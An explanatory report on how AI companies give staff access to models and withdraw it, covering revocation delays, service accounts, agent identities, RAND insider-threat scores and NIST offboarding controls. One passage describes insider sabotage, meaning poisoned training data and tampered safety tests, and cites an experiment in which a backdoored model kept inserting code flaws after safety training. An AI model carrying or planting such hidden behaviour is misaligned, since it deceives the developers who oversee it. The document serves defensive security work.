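# Withdrawing and granting staff access to AI systems: offboarding deadlines, security onboarding and signed policies

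## How staff are given access to AI systems and how it is withdrawn

Access management is the part of information security that deals with who may use which systems, and for how long. An organisation gives a new engineer an account during onboarding, adds permissions as the work requires them, and withdraws all access during offboarding, when the engineer leaves. Offboarding also includes recovering devices and reminding the person of duties that continue after the job. Companies that build or run AI systems manage access with much the same tools as banks, hospitals and software firms, because they rent the same clouds and buy the same login services. Most of the technical documentation on the subject is not specific to AI.

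AI companies differ from other employers in what a staff account can reach. A trained model consists of weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) points out that a thief can also retrain the copy a little to remove its safety measures. Algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how behind a model, are also valuable, and they are harder to secure. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, explains that a company can keep weights on a few secured servers, while insights sit in code, documents, chat messages, hard drives and researchers' heads. Closing an account doesn't remove what a researcher remembers, so the company has to rely on agreements and reminders to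 protect much of that knowledge.

### Who holds access, and to what

An insider is anyone who has or once had authorised access, including interns, contractors and former staff as well as current employees. Researchers at an AI developer typically work with training code, experiment logs and checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model's weights saved during training. Infrastructure engineers run the machines. They often see less of the research, but their administrative consoles let them read other people's storage and grant new permissions. Many employees in other roles also use unreleased models every day. Staff who already have access do not need to break in, as an outside hacker would. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* judges that an outside hacker would probably find an internal model no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder.

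Contractors may have any of these kinds of access, usually for a fixed period. Outside testers are a special case: developers give them access to probe a model for dangerous abilities, sometimes before release. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that more access means more chances for a leak, and that a tester who reviews several companies' models could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. One remedy it lists is structured access, in which the tester works with the model through a controlled interface and never holds the files.

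Some organisations that deploy AI run models on their own machines, and their staff can reach weights and training data directly. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on hidden backdoors in AI models, describes how such insiders can poison a training set, plant a trigger or copy proprietary weights without the elaborate break-in an outsider would need. Other organisations only rent a model over the internet. Their staff have no access to the weights, but they can still see a lot of other material. According to OpenAI's *Managing projects in the API platform*, members of a project on its customer platform can see the project's files, stored conversation threads and fine-tuned models (models the customer has trained further on its own data).

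### Onboarding, in order

Security onboarding is the screening, agreements, training and policy signing that a person completes before getting access or soon after. The employer first screens applicants by confirming who they are and usually checking their work history and criminal record. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, says the commercial background checks that most technology companies use are insufficient against state-backed recruitment. It gives the example of North Korean operatives who have obtained US IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated images. Some of them work through "laptop farms", where an accomplice keeps the company's computers at a US address. A background check on a stolen identity may well come back clean because the record belongs to a real person who has done nothing wrong.

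How much screening a company needs depends on whom it wants to keep out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five security levels for algorithmic insights, each matched to a stronger class of attacker. The third level introduces a formal programme against insider threats. The top two include vetting to government standards, and they doubt that a company could manage everything at those levels without a government's help. *AI Security Priorities* also points to limiting the number of people with access, which RAND had already made a priority in its 2024 work on securing weights. This leaves fewer people to vet, train and offboard.

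Next the person signs a confidentiality agreement, which normally stays in force after they leave the job. They then take training on topics such as where they may copy sensitive files, which tools they may use and how to report a lost laptop. After the training, they complete a policy acknowledgment, a recorded statement that they have read the security policy and agree to follow it. This is often a dated click in a training system.

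Staff are supposed to get access only after screening. Someone in human resources (HR) creates a personnel record, which triggers the creation of an account with the identity provider, the central login service that checks a person's password and confirms their identity to other applications. Membership in groups then gives the person access to particular systems, with one group for the code and another for the training cluster. Software can create and remove accounts in each application automatically through a standard called SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management). Companies under pressure to release products do not always follow this order. If a new hire gets access to the cluster on Monday and the screening result arrives on Thursday, they have had three days of unscreened access.

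So far, every permission has been recorded in a central system. The difficulty begins in the following months, when the engineer generates a key to log in to a training machine, creates another so that a script can call a model, learns the password to a team account, signs up for an outside tool and schedules a nightly job. This is all ordinary work, but none of it has to appear in the record that HR closes when the engineer leaves.

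### The three events that should end access

Departure is the obvious one. A resignation gives the company weeks to prepare, a dismissal perhaps an hour. In mass layoffs, writes Doelling (2025), in *The Security Risk No One Talks About During Layoffs*, IT teams may receive lists of hundreds of names and have hours or minutes to act on them. (Doelling works for JumpCloud, which sells software for this purpose, though the description is plausible enough.)

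A transfer to another role is harder to handle well than a departure. The person still works there, so the central login must stay on, and someone has to decide which permissions belong to the old job and which to the new one. The new team will ask for the access its colleague needs, but the old team has no such reason to ask for a removal, so people who move several times can collect permissions from every job they have held. Access that still works after the role that justified it has ended is called residual access. A researcher who has left the pre-training team but can still read its checkpoints has residual access, just as a former employee with a working login would.

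The end date of a contract is known in advance, so an administrator can set the account to expire then from the first day. But contracts can end early, and a contractor may not be in the HR system, leaving only a manager who knows when the work stops. Cloud providers have features for this case. AWS's *Revoke Temporary delegation access* describes sessions for outside suppliers that expire after an approved period, and that the customer can end sooner if the supplier finishes early.

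### What has to stop working

Access revocation means making a person's accounts, keys, sessions and badges stop working. Some standards and laws set deadlines for it. It takes several separate steps, starting with telling whoever controls the accounts the end date in the personnel record. Some companies do this through software, others by email or a support ticket.

The next step is to disable the central login. For its identity provider, Entra ID, Microsoft tells administrators to disable the account, revoke the person's refresh tokens and disable their registered devices. A company that also keeps an older user directory on its own servers should disable the account there too and change the password twice. The second change guards against an intruder reusing a stored form of the old password while the servers are still copying the new one to each other.

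After this, nobody can log in afresh as that person, but existing sessions can continue for a time. At login, Entra ID issues an access token, which opens a particular application and lasts one hour by default, and a refresh token, which the application exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. Revoking the refresh token prevents this exchange, but the current access token keeps working until it expires. *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, states that an administrator cannot revoke a Microsoft 365 access token and has to let it expire. Microsoft has since added continuous access evaluation, which cuts tokens off in near real time, but only in applications that support it.

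Applications that run in a browser can leave a longer gap before access ends. Each application issues its own session cookie, and its own settings then determine when it sends the user back to the central login. Microsoft warns that this may never happen while the cookie remains valid, and that Entra ID cannot directly cancel a cookie that another application issued. With automatic deprovisioning, Entra ID passes the account closure to connected applications, typically in a cycle of 20 to 40 minutes, and applications configured to do so then end the person's sessions.

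In their basic form, the keys used for SSH, the usual way to get a command line on a remote machine, do not depend on the central login. An engineer keeps a private key on a laptop and puts the matching public key on each machine, which then accepts a login from anyone who holds the private key. Disabling the engineer's account at the identity provider does not remove the public key. A former employee might still be unable to reach the machine if the company's network requires the central login first, but the key keeps working until somebody deletes the public key from every machine that has a copy.

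Programs send API keys, which are secret strings, with each request in place of a password. Whether a key stops working when a staff member leaves depends on the service and the type of key. Anthropic's *Admin API*, the documentation for managing an organisation's account on its Claude platform, distinguishes several types. A personal key stops working when an administrator removes its user from the organisation. A service account key, which belongs to a piece of software, keeps working after its creator is removed. So does a workspace key, which is not tied to an individual, except in the workspace for the coding tool Claude Code, where each key stops working when its creator's membership ends. A key may also have no expiry date. A year earlier, in documentation from October 2025, Anthropic told customers that API keys persisted when a user left because they belonged to the organisation.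 That rule was simpler but worse for offboarding. These rules cover Anthropic's customers and do not describe how the company treats its own staff.

According to the same documentation, a customer's offboarding script can use the Admin API to remove ordinary members, but not members with the admin role. Someone has to remember to remove these accounts, the most powerful ones, by hand.

On a cloud platform, an engineer usually works by taking on a role, a bundle of permissions that comes with temporary credentials. In an example from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, an employee takes on a role at 8 AM in a session that lasts 12 hours, the longest AWS allows. The company revokes the employee's credentials at the identity provider at 9 AM, but the cloud session continues until 8 PM. Sessions last one hour by default, but companies lengthen them so that staff don't have to keep logging in.

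An administrator can end such a session early. The simplest method, described in AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, is a button that blocks every session of the role that began before a chosen moment, with an allowance of about 30 seconds for the change to take effect. This affects everyone using the role, and some may lose unsaved work. A more precise method is a rule that denies all access to one named person. That rule can miss someone who used the first role to take on a second under another session name, so AWS advises customers to record the original user's identity in each session, which carries over from role to role. The rule also has no effect in the organisation's top-level management account, where an administrator has to write a separate one. Neither method would stop an employee who had also created long-lived access keys for a separate cloud user.

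Service accounts are used by software and have no person's login attached. Google Cloud contrasts them with staff accounts, which follow a joiner-mover-leaver process. A service account doesn't belong to any employee, so it stays open when someone leaves, and that person may still know its key. OpenAI's platform shows a new service account's key once, to the person who creates the account, and by default that key can read and write everything in the project. Google Cloud also describes how someone can use a service account without knowing its key. A user who can log in to a machine over SSH can run code there with all the permissions of the machine's service account. If a training machine's service account can read the checkpoint store, anyone who still has a working SSH key to that machine can get the model weights, even if they have left the company and their own permissions have been revoked.

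When someone who uses a shared account leaves, the password has to be changed, because one person's access can't be removed separately. The rest of the team then has to learn the new password, and teams tend to put this off.

Departing staff can also keep access to company data through personal cloud accounts and outside applications. Good evidence about this is scarce, and most descriptions come from companies that sell security tools. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Offboarding Under Pressure* (2026), written by the vendor Valence Security, lists the usual kinds of access that remain: a local password on a service such as GitHub that bypasses the central login, a personal email address with access to company files, a public link to a document, and a forgotten AI tool that someone connected to company data. These mechanisms are real and easy to check, though a vendor has reasons to stress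 them. Company administrators don't control personal accounts, so they can only remove an account's permission to reach company files, and only if they know about it.

Finally, security staff deactivate the badge and recover the laptop. If the laptop is elsewhere, an administrator can send a command to erase it, but the command takes effect only when the laptop connects to the internet. Until then, Microsoft notes, the files stored on it remain. Doelling adds that synchronised files may also remain on home computers, and saved passwords in browsers. A copy that has left the company does not depend on any account, so revoking access does not remove it.

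### Agents and scheduled jobs that a leaver set up

A scheduled job is a program that runs at set times without anyone present, such as a nightly script that copies checkpoints to backup storage. Whether it keeps running after its author leaves depends on whose credential it uses. A job on a service account will continue, but one that uses the author's personal key will fail after offboarding if the service ties such keys to their owners, perhaps in the middle of something important.

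That difference gives companies a reason to move their jobs to service accounts. According to *Safely Removing Team Members With Active API Keys*, Deepgram, which sells speech AI, cancels a member's keys along with the membership so that former staff cannot keep access. It therefore advises customers to create the keys for live products under a stable service account. The advice is sensible, but it means that the automatic cancellation no longer covers the most important credentials. Customers have to change those keys themselves whenever someone who has seen them leaves. In 2025 the software security group OWASP published a ranking of risks from non-human identities, such as service accounts and keys. According to a summary by the security firm Kratikal, the failure to remove unneeded identities ranked first.

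AI agents, programs in which a model chooses its own steps and has permission to carry them out, raise the same problem, and how to handle it is less settled. An agent that acts on a user's authority loses its access when the user's tokens expire, but one with its own identity can go on reading files and running code after the engineer who built it has left.

Microsoft has gone furthest in writing rules for this. In its system, an agent's identity can have an owner, who handles the technical side, including credentials, and must have at least one sponsor, who answers for its purpose and decides whether it should continue. Microsoft says the creator of an unpublished agent often serves as its sponsor. When a sponsor leaves, the sponsorship passes to the sponsor's manager, but it is unclear whether this happens automatically. Microsoft's guide for administrators describes the transfer as automatic,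 while another Microsoft page lists it as a task that an administrator selects when setting up a workflow for leavers, so it would be wise for customers to test it.

In either case the agent keeps running. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* states that there is "no runtime impact", so people who depend on the agent are not interrupted. However, the new sponsor becomes accountable for a program they may never have heard of, and the program keeps the same permissions. Changing the sponsor also does not cancel any copy of the agent's credential that the leaver kept. The new sponsor can disable the agent, and administrators can also disable the template from which a family of agents is created or block every agent in the organisation. Microsoft cautions against blocking every agent lightly, because doing so can break existing services and push teams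 towards older kinds of account that are harder to see.

There is no general standard yet for managing the identity and access of AI agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on the subject in February 2026. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys, how an agent should hold authority on someone else's behalf, and how to bind an agent's identity to a human's. They suggest SCIM, the standard already used to remove staff accounts, as one possible way to remove agents too. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to the notice for Galluzzo's (2026) conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. Until NIST publishes a guide, a company has to keep its own list of which agents each person has built.

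### How long access lasts after a role ends

For any one credential, the time it goes on working after the role ends is a sum of three parts:

*delay = notification time + processing time + remaining lifetime*

Notification time runs from the end of the role until a person or program that can act on the credential is notified. Processing time runs from that notification until the action is complete. Remaining lifetime is how long the credential still works afterwards. It is zero if an administrator deletes a key from a service that checks keys on every request, and up to 12 hours for the AWS session above.

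The person's revocation delay is the longest of these sums. An average would be misleading because a person needs only one working credential to get in.

In a hypothetical case, an engineer's job ends on Friday at 17:00. HR tells the IT team 64 hours later, on Monday at 9:00, and the team disables the engineer's central login by 10:00. But at 8:00 that morning the engineer opened a 12-hour cloud session, due to last until 20:00. The engineer also has an API key with no expiry date, created long ago for a script under a service account. The IT team doesn't know the key exists until someone finds it in a periodic review, 90 days after the engineer's departure. Google Cloud service account keys, for example, do not expire by default, which Google says is to keep running services from breaking.

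| Credential | Notification | Processing | Remaining lifetime | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central login | 64 hours | 1 hour | 0 | 65 hours |
| 12-hour cloud session, opened Monday 8:00 | 64 hours | 1 hour | 10 hours | 75 hours |
| API key, found after 90 days | 2,160 hours | 1 hour | 0 | 2,161 hours |

The engineer's revocation delay is 2,161 hours, a little over 90 days. If the review had missed the key, the delay would have continued indefinitely.

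If HR instead sends the news the minute the job ends, the login stops working after one hour. The cloud session stops after at most 13 hours, if the engineer opened a new one just before the login closed. The total for the person is still 2,161 hours, because the key is unaffected. A company that reports how fast it disables accounts is reporting the first row of the table, which may be a very poor guide to the last row.

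Another limit of the sum is that it measures how long access stays open, which is a poor guide to how much someone takes. According to *AI Security Priorities*, a single compromised insider could take years of research in minutes. If someone plans to do that, revoking their access after 65 hours rather than 75 makes little difference, and even immediate revocation does nothing about files they copied the Thursday before. Fast revocation does more against someone who had no such plan before being dismissed, and against a stranger who finds an old key that nobody cancelled.

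### Access that ends by itself

Most of the permissions described so far are standing access, which stays in force until someone removes it. With just-in-time access, a staff member requests a permission when a task requires it, the request is approved by a person or a rule, and the permission ends automatically after a set period.

Suppose the engineer in the invented case could read the checkpoint store only through one-hour grants, each approved separately, and received the last one at 16:30 on Friday. That grant expires at 17:30, half an hour after the engineer leaves, even though HR's message still doesn't arrive until Monday.

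Short credential lifetimes alone do not make the delay independent of HR. Suppose the system issues a new one-hour credential to anybody with a working login, without further checks. The engineer can then renew all weekend. If the login closes on Monday at 10:00, the last credential expires within the hour, and the total delay is up to 66 hours. The short lifetime has cut the third part of the delay from ten hours to one but has not changed the first two. To remove the dependence on HR, each renewal needs a new decision by someone who would know that the engineer had left, or by a system that would have a record of it. Much of the benefit is lost if an approver accepts every request without checking.

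Cloud providers offer ways to limit how long access lasts. Google Cloud describes a broker, a small program that is the only part of an application allowed to request short-lived credentials, which it passes to the other parts as they need them. Google Cloud also compares giving people temporary extra permissions to *sudo*, the Linux command that lets a user perform a single action with an administrator's powers. For any long-lived keys that remain, it recommends setting expiry times and replacing the keys regularly, and it advises users not to pass keys to one another. For AI agents, Microsoft offers packages of permissions that expire on a set date. The sponsor gets a warning and can request an extension, which starts a new round of approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the access ends.

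AWS recommends sessions of perhaps an hour or less for live services, but accepts longer ones for development because people's work is interrupted whenever a session expires. Training a large model can take weeks, and companies don't want a run to stop overnight because nobody is there to approve continued access. They therefore give the run a service account, which puts the standing access they took from their researchers on a machine those researchers can log in to.

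Expiry also protects only credentials that have an expiry date. Open Data Hub, an open-source platform that organisations use to run AI models for their own staff, has two kinds of key. A clean-up program runs every 15 minutes and deletes short-lived keys that have expired. Regular keys, according to Open Data Hub's *API Key Administration*, stay until someone revokes them by hand.

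## Expert assessments of what insiders can do with models and weights

A key that still works after its owner has left can lead to several kinds of harm. Revoking it prevents some of them almost completely and does nothing about others, so the value of prompt revocation depends on which harm a company fears most. Much of the thinking on this comes from panels of specialists, who estimated what insiders and outside attackers could do rather than counting actual incidents.

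### Four harms, and what revocation does about each

Once someone copies a model's weights, its developer permanently loses control of the model. According to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a thief would want the weights more than anything else because having them avoids the expense of training, which reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief would then need only the model's architecture, which they might infer from the weights, and computers to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per 750 words. Revoking access prevents later copying but cannot recover weights that have already been copied.

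Stopping staff from taking algorithmic insights is harder because the insights vary so much in size. A training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Revoking access protects it because a researcher who hasn't already copied it will struggle to rebuild it from memory. But revoking access doesn't protect insights that are short enough to remember. Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that even something as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

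Revoking access does stop former staff from updating that knowledge. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If a company keeps up that pace, a researcher who left a year ago remembers methods that need nearly three times as much computing as the current ones, which a former employee with residual access can still read.

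Staff can also misuse a model without stealing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* reports that developers use their most capable models internally for weeks or months before release, and that some staff work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it, and then gave it only to selected cybersecurity partners because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. An insider could use such a model for large cyberattacks or work on biological weapons.

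Revoking access is most effective against this kind of misuse. The model runs on the developer's machines, so a person whose logins and keys have all stopped working can't use it unless they have already copied the weights. One forgotten API key to an internal service would be enough for them to keep using it. The danger also shrinks when the developer releases the model, since old access then offers little that the public doesn't have, apart from the version without filters.

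The same guide describes how an insider could sabotage a model without taking it, by poisoning the synthetic data used to train the next model, tampering with safety tests, or corrupting the training code. The damage can build up from one generation of models to the next, and it may be hard to detect. Revoking the person's access prevents further changes but does not reverse earlier ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment that suggests hidden changes can be hard to remove. Researchers trained a model to put security flaws into code when the year changed from 2023 to 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. After a suspicious departure, a company would have to review what the person changed, which is possible only if it kept good logs.

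Neither RAND study assesses sabotage as a harm in its own right. The 2024 study leaves out the poisoning of training data because thieves are unlikely to need it to steal weights, and the 2026 study deals with secrets getting out.

### Means, motive and opportunity

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* is a guide for developers who must report to regulators on the risks of their internal models. It analyses insider threats in terms of means, motive and opportunity, and treats harm as possible only when a person has all three.

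An insider's means are what the internal model enables them to do. Developers can test this by comparing how much help people get from the internal model and from public ones, running benchmarks on biological, chemical and cyber tasks, and checking how well the model resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass its restrictions. The evidence on motive is less direct, and the guide calls for a description of how the company vets staff, its records of security violations and statistics from its insider-risk programme. For opportunity, it calls for details of how many people hold each tier of access, how the company monitors them, what prevents misuse, and how the company protects staff against social engineering, in which an attacker tricks them into helping.

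Revoking a leaver's access mainly reduces their opportunity to do harm. It also removes some of their means, because an internal model is a tool for doing damage as well as a target for theft. Evidence on opportunity is misleading when former employees still have access. If a company reports that 40 people can reach its weights, but omits five former employees whose keys still work, the true figure is 45.

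Training and signed policies have to work mostly through motive, by making people think about the consequences, and motive is the hardest of the three to observe. A clean vetting result describes a person when they joined, but a dismissal three years later may change their attitude within an hour, while the company is still trying to close their accounts. The three factors also fit careless disclosure badly, because a researcher who talks too freely at a conference dinner has no motive, yet training might help them.

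The guide lists things to report but does not estimate how likely they are to lead to harm. It recommends that developers send the insider material to regulators in a confidential annex, since a public account of a company's defences could help an insider get round them. That is sensible, but it means outsiders will see little of the evidence.

### How likely an attack is to succeed

The 2024 study tried to quantify the risk. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, six government security specialists and only two specialists in insider threats. From the interviews and published sources, RAND compiled 38 attack vectors, meaning routes by which someone could get closer to a model's weights. Each route had to be supported by evidence that attackers had used it or by several experts.

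RAND also defined five classes of attacker, based on their people, time and money, and five security levels. Each level is meant to stop the attacker class with the same number. RAND put insiders and organised criminals together in the third class because defending against either costs about the same, although an insider usually starts with access and has far less money and expertise than a criminal group.

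For each combination of route and attacker, the experts gave a score from 1 to 5. Each score stands for a range of probabilities that a single operation succeeds against a single target: up to 20% for a score of 1, then 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, and more than 80% for a score of 5. Two of the routes bear directly on staff access. RAND scored them as follows:

| Attacker class | Approximate resources | Exposed credentials | Bribes and cooperation |
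|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | 3 (40–60%) | 1 (up to 20%) |
| 2. Opportunistic professionals | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | 3 (40–60%) | 1 (up to 20%) |
| 3. Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | 4 (60–80%) | 4 (60–80%) |
| 4. Standard state operations | 100 people, one year, $10 million | 5 (over 80%) | 4 (60–80%) |
| 5. Top-priority state operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | 5 (over 80%) | 5 (over 80%) |

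An attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even when several harder steps remain, so an amateur's score of 40–60% is not the chance of stealing a leading AI model. The scores also assume that the victim is an average technology company with only basic security, equivalent to RAND's level 1. A company with better defences should do better, and several AI developers have published security levels of their own. Each score describes the most capable attacker in its class, so the scores in the third row may apply more to a well-funded gang than to an unhappy employee.

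Subject to those limits, the scores on exposed credentials are a reason to treat old keys as a risk, since a stranger with no special skill may find one that an engineer left in a code repository years ago. But the scores also cover credentials that current staff handle carelessly, and RAND does not say what share belongs to people who have left.

Bribery is different because it depends heavily on money and connections, so its score jumps from 1 to 4 between the second and third classes. The category includes persuading people who already have a grievance or a cause. Revocation leaves fewer people whose access is worth buying, although former employees can still sell what they remember.

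The experts agreed more closely on insider threats than on most points, generally considering them a significant risk that deserved significant effort. The framework includes defences against insiders only from level 3, although RAND warns that insiders are among the biggest risks to a company at level 2. Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unjustified or impossible. As a compromise, RAND suggests letting staff work with the weights through software that makes copying difficult, so that fewer of them need access to the files themselves.

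### Former employees and the knowledge they carry

The 2024 list has no separate entry for former employees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added one when they extended the framework from weights to algorithmic insights, in work RAND published in July 2026.

The researchers consulted 20 experts, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten by correspondence. Two weeks before the workshop, participants received a worksheet for rating how feasible each attack was and how well various measures would work against it. At the workshop they argued over the ratings and proposed changes. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each, and later took comments on a draft from participants and from attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Security engineers and security managers were the largest groups. Three participants knew about attacks that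 work through people, such as bribery and seduction, and only one was an expert in AI research.

To set the security levels, the team calculated "gap scores", which compare what an attacker can do with how strong the defences are. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the experts gave yes-or-no ratings, which the team combined and converted to a five-point scale. The resulting scores reflect how many experts thought an attack feasible, while the 2024 study's scores reflect the probability of success, so the two sets are not comparable. Readers also can't check the new scores, because the appendix cited for the full results covers a different subject.

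The new list has 44 attack vectors, 38 of them taken from the work on weights. The other six were added mainly because people can pass on an insight by talking about it or showing it. They include former employees, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and elicitation, in which an intelligence officer draws out secrets through apparently innocent conversation.

The entry on former employees, in Appendix B, covers information that leavers hold in digital form, on paper or in their heads. Leavers may pass it on under pressure, for money, out of conviction, to get ahead at a competitor, or by accident. Many don't realise that what they know is proprietary. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend confidentiality agreements, screening during offboarding, and telling leavers the consequences of sharing secrets. They don't mention closing accounts here, which makes sense if the main concern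 is what leavers remember. Their example, a US indictment from 2025, concerns someone who allegedly uploaded technical files before leaving to start a company, so revoking access faster after the departure would not have prevented that upload.

The experts judged that even the weakest class of attackers could exploit former employees, exposed credentials and badly configured systems. These attacks depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. A competitor with no knowledge of hacking could hire a former researcher and ask how the last model was trained.

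### Which measures appear at which level

The security levels are ordered by the strength of the attacker rather than by the order of events in a person's career, which is why rules for leaving come before checks on joining.

At level 1, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend confidentiality agreements that explicitly name algorithmic insights and supplement technical controls rather than replace them. Level 2 adds structured offboarding. Besides the usual steps of recovering devices and reminding leavers of their duties, the organization should get confirmation that they have returned or deleted data held in personal accounts. It should also revoke all digital and physical access in a "timely" way, though no deadline in hours is given. Researchers also receive training at level 2 on digital security and how adversaries try to get secrets out of people. Basic security training for new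 staff starts at level 1, because each insight level includes the matching level of the 2024 framework.

Screening of new staff for sensitive roles and just-in-time access for administrators start only at level 3. Level 3 also includes software that looks for unusual behaviour, random checks on how staff handle sensitive material, and a separate confidentiality agreement for each area of research. The higher levels affect private life more. At level 4, staff need approval for foreign travel and must take holidays so that someone else does their job for a while and may notice irregularities. At level 5, staff may have to live on site.

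No measure on the list erases people's memories. The closest substitute is compartmentalisation, which limits what each person learns. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate it with an invented Dr Chen, who works on training data and wants to know how it affects a secret training recipe. In a company with no restrictions, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, Chen's manager asks the team that owns the recipe, and the team sends a summary of the part Chen needs. At level 3, the team sends the summary through a logged channel, and a monitoring system flags the transfer. If Chen then leaves, Chen knows only the summary, even if the company is slow to close the account.

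This slows research, since ideas often come from combining different areas. The experts didn't dispute that strict measures had significant drawbacks, and those who stressed the drawbacks didn't generally deny that strong security was needed. They disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets justified such measures.

### How long it takes to copy a model

Neither study sets a deadline for revocation. For model weights, some arithmetic shows what a deadline could achieve, because the files are large and take time to move:

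*copying time in seconds = 8 × file size in bytes ÷ speed in bits per second*

RAND assumed that leading models take up terabytes of storage. Sending one terabyte out of a company's network takes about 2.2 hours over a connection of 1 gigabit per second. If the company limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the same transfer takes a little over nine days.

The table shows how much an insider can take before their access ends. The two longest delays in ending access are for the login and the forgotten API key in the hypothetical example of the engineer who left on a Friday.

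| Time before access ends | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.45 terabytes | 0.0045 terabytes |
| 24 hours | 10.8 terabytes | 0.11 terabytes |
| 65 hours | 29 terabytes | 0.29 terabytes |
| 2,161 hours | 972 terabytes | 9.7 terabytes |

Without a limit on outgoing traffic, a 24-hour deadline does little to protect a one-terabyte model, because a departing employee could copy it ten times in that time. With the limit, only about 11% of the weights could get out in 24 hours, which is not enough for a working model. Any limit below about 93 megabits per second would keep part of the terabyte inside for the full day. But if a company overlooks a key for 90 days, even the slow connection could carry more than nine complete copies.

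The calculation makes several assumptions that favor the defender. It assumes that copying starts when the job ends, but someone working two weeks' notice could copy the whole file over the slow connection before leaving. It assumes that the limit covers every way of taking data out, including portable drives. A thief could also shrink the file by storing each weight less precisely. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 would cut the slow copying time to 2.3 days, which is longer than the 24-hour deadline but shorter than the 65 hours for which the engineer's login stayed open. The limit hardly matters for algorithmic insights, because a 100-kilobyte document describing a training method gets through in less than a tenth of a second.

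At level 4, RAND's framework introduces output limits built into the hardware, about which the experts disagreed sharply. Some thought such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others said they would not work and would seriously damage legitimate use. The arithmetic supports the first group only on whether the limits would slow a thief down, and does not measure how much ordinary work would suffer.

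### How often insiders do harm

Each expert score gives the chance that an insider who tries to steal or misuse a model will succeed. The overall risk also depends on how many people try, so the scores alone cannot show how often this happens. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of ten succeeds is about 65%. Neither study estimates the number of attempts, which might differ a great deal between a small start-up and a famous laboratory.

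Public cases are also a poor guide to that number. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. They may well be right, but outsiders can't check their claim, and it concerns foreign intelligence services more than former employees who still have a password.

Experts' assessments also depend on their backgrounds. In the 2026 study, people from conventional cybersecurity doubted that expensive physical protections such as soundproofed rooms were worthwhile, while those from the intelligence world mostly considered them essential. A panel with a different mix of careers might have defined the levels differently.

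The studies are even less useful for comparing one measure with another. RAND's experts agreed more about which measures belonged at each level than about which were most effective. Structured offboarding is at level 2 because specialists think a well-run company should have it. Neither panel measured how many thefts it prevents, or whether closing accounts within an hour prevents more thefts than closing them within a day.

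## Deadlines and signed policies in standards and law

RAND's experts wanted companies to revoke a leaver's access in a "timely" way but did not specify a number of hours. Some other industries have fixed deadlines. A North American power company has 24 hours to remove a dismissed control-room operator's access, and US regulators have proposed giving hospitals one hour. Few of these rules bind an AI developer directly, although a developer may agree to one in a contract or adopt one to get certified. The main laws written for AI set deadlines for reporting certain incidents, but not for closing a former employee's account.

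### A federal catalogue that leaves the number blank

Many US security rules draw on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the standards institute NIST. Federal agencies have to use it, and other organisations adopt it by choice or because a customer requires it. FedRAMP's *Personnel Security (PS)* reproduces the current text of PS-4, the catalogue's control on departures. Under PS-4, when someone's employment ends, the organisation must disable their system access within a set period, revoke their credentials, hold an exit interview that covers security, recover its property, and keep access to whatever the person controlled.

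Each organisation sets the length of the period. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *PS-4 Personnel Termination* sets it at 72 hours from the last working day, unless a supervisor or HR directs otherwise. In the earlier example of the engineer who left on a Friday, the central login closed after 65 hours, which would meet the university's deadline, but the cloud session ended after 75 hours, which would not.

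PS-4 sets a deadline for disabling system access but not for revoking credentials, which it lists separately. Depending on how strict they are, auditors could read "system access" as only the login or as every key the person ever made. The control requires revoking credentials "associated with the individual", which may not include the engineer's forgotten API key because it belonged to a service account.

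AC-2, a companion control on accounts, has its own blank for how soon someone must tell account managers that a user has left or moved. FedRAMP's *Access Control (AC)* also includes a requirement for a process to change shared passwords when someone leaves the group, again with no deadline. An organisation that fills in every blank has therefore limited how long notification and much of the processing can take, but it may have done nothing about a key missing from its records.

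For transfers, PS-5 requires the organisation to review whether the person still needs each permission and to begin any changes within a period the organisation chooses. The control sets no deadline for finishing them. PS-7 covers contractors, who may be missing from the HR system. Their employer must notify the organisation, within a chosen period, when someone who holds credentials leaves or transfers.

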